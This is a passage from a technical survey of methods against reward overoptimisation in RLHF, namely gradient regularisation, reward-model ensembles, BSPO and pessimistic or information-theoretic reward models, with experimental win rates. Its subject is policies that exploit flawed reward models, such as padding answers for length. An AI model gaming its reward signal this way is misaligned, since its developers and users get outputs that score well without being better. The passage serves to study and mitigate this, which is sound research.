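where ∇J is the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights very slightly along it, and computes the gradient again for the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights so that the gradient shrinks. In one set of runs, this raised the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

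The argument for accuracy assumes that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. So if the reward model gives very different scores to two almost identical answers, at least one score must be wrong. A paraphrase penalty uses this assumption to correct the reward model, whereas gradient regularisation steers the policy away from regions where similar answers get very different scores. The formal proof covers policies with continuous actions and normally distributed noise, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

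Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the preference pairs and judged the trained policies' answers against reference answers. The table gives the win rates for three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with each method's strength tuned separately.

| Limit on the policy | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
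| None, after reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation beat the next best method at every policy size, by 1.1 to 6.4 points. The largest lead, for the 3-billion-parameter policy, comes from a single run. The same model also labelled the data and judged the results, which could hide errors that the judge shares with the reward model.

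For the middle size, the team repeated the process twice more, each time with a new starting policy and a new reward model, and plotted the win rates against the reward models' accuracy.

| Limit on the policy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 (most accurate reward model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

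Gradient regularisation worked best with the two weaker reward models, and resets worked best with the strongest. Ackermann and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient regularisation is more robust to an inaccurate reward model, but three runs are only suggestive evidence. Win rates differed much more between runs (by 12 to 20 points for each method) than between methods within a run (by 2 to 6 points). The reward model and starting policy together therefore mattered more than the choice of limit, but the experiment can't separate their effects because both changed from run to run.

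Limiting the policy can partly make up for a weak source of rewards. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5% of school maths problems before training. After training with a language model of the same size as the judge, it solved 1.9% with no limit, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. A smaller policy did about as well with this judge and gradient regularisation as with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no limit.

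Gradient regularisation helps the policy avoid narrow peaks in the reward model's scores, but Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may lead the policy to a broad region where the scores are consistently too high.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, usually trained with different random seeds, and gives less credit where they disagree. The simplest rule takes the mean. More cautious rules take the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

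r̃ = −β_KL × log E[exp(−r / β_KL)]

where E is the average over the reward models. Suppose that four reward models score an answer 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and −2.0. Their mean is 1.0. The formula gives 0.84 for β_KL = 10, −0.67 for β_KL = 1 and −1.86 for β_KL = 0.1, which is close to the lowest score. The weaker the KL penalty, the more weight the formula gives to the least favourable reward model. An answer that all four score 1.0 keeps its score of 1.0.

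Ensembles of reward models don't protect against an error that all their members share. If all the members learned from labels that favour long answers, they will probably all favour long answers. *Helping or Herding?* reached the same conclusion in 2023, finding that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it. Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and scoring.

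### Limits on both sides

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several limits on the policy, using regularised reward models throughout. Like those trained with GRM, these reward models also learn to predict the next token in the preference data. The paper's method, BSPO, uses these predictions to detect tokens that the preference data would not contain at that point, and gives those tokens the lowest possible value during policy training.

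The reward model was much less accurate on answers with these unfamiliar tokens. It matched the gold model on 58.1% of pairs with such answers and 75.9% of pairs without them. As training continued, policies produced more answers with these tokens, so the reward model's accuracy on their answers fell even though the reward model didn't change.

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the reward and two rules for ensembles of four reward models. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three sizes of reward model, while most of the other methods still overoptimised. The text-generation loss in the reward model was therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation, even when combined with some limits on the policy. In the original GRM experiments, by contrast, the gold reward kept rising under PPO with no KL penalty. The two studies used different policies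 and data, so whether a regulariser is sufficient may depend on the setting.

There is also evidence that a reward-side limit can replace the KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + λ × preference loss

At each step, training lowers the reward model's score for the highest-scoring of n sampled answers, unless the preference data support the high score. Here λ is the weight of the preference loss, so a smaller λ makes the reward model more pessimistic. Ordinary training has already made the preference loss about as low as it can get, so the extra term, which makes scores more cautious, will usually raise that loss on the training pairs.

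On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the win rate of best-of-n answers against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. It moved far from the starting policy but still produced good summaries, generally as good as or better than those from DPO and two related methods, which limit KL divergence. Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can exclude good policies simply because they are far from the starting policy.

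Other work uses both kinds of limit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* adds a penalty on the policy to InfoRM's bottleneck in the reward model. For an answer with hidden features h, measured from their average for the starting policy's answers, the policy trains on roughly

r(x, y) − √B × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where Σ describes how those features vary across ordinary answers and B sets the strength. The subtracted term is large for answers whose features are unusual. It follows from assuming that the reward model's final weights are uncertain and taking the lowest score that they allow. A KL penalty, by contrast, counts every change in the policy's wording, including changes that don't affect the reward model's features.

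Adversarial training also improved policies at both KL coefficients that Tamber and colleagues tried, so the better reward model still helped despite the KL penalty.

Length bias is the clearest example of why a limit on the policy may not be enough. If 10% of the starting policy's answers are padded, a policy that always pads has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, which is lower than best-of-64's. A KL limit loose enough to allow useful training would also allow this. Gradient regularisation may not prevent it if scores rise smoothly with length, and an ensemble won't if all its members learned from the same biased labels. To stop the policy from padding, the developer has to change how the reward model scores length.
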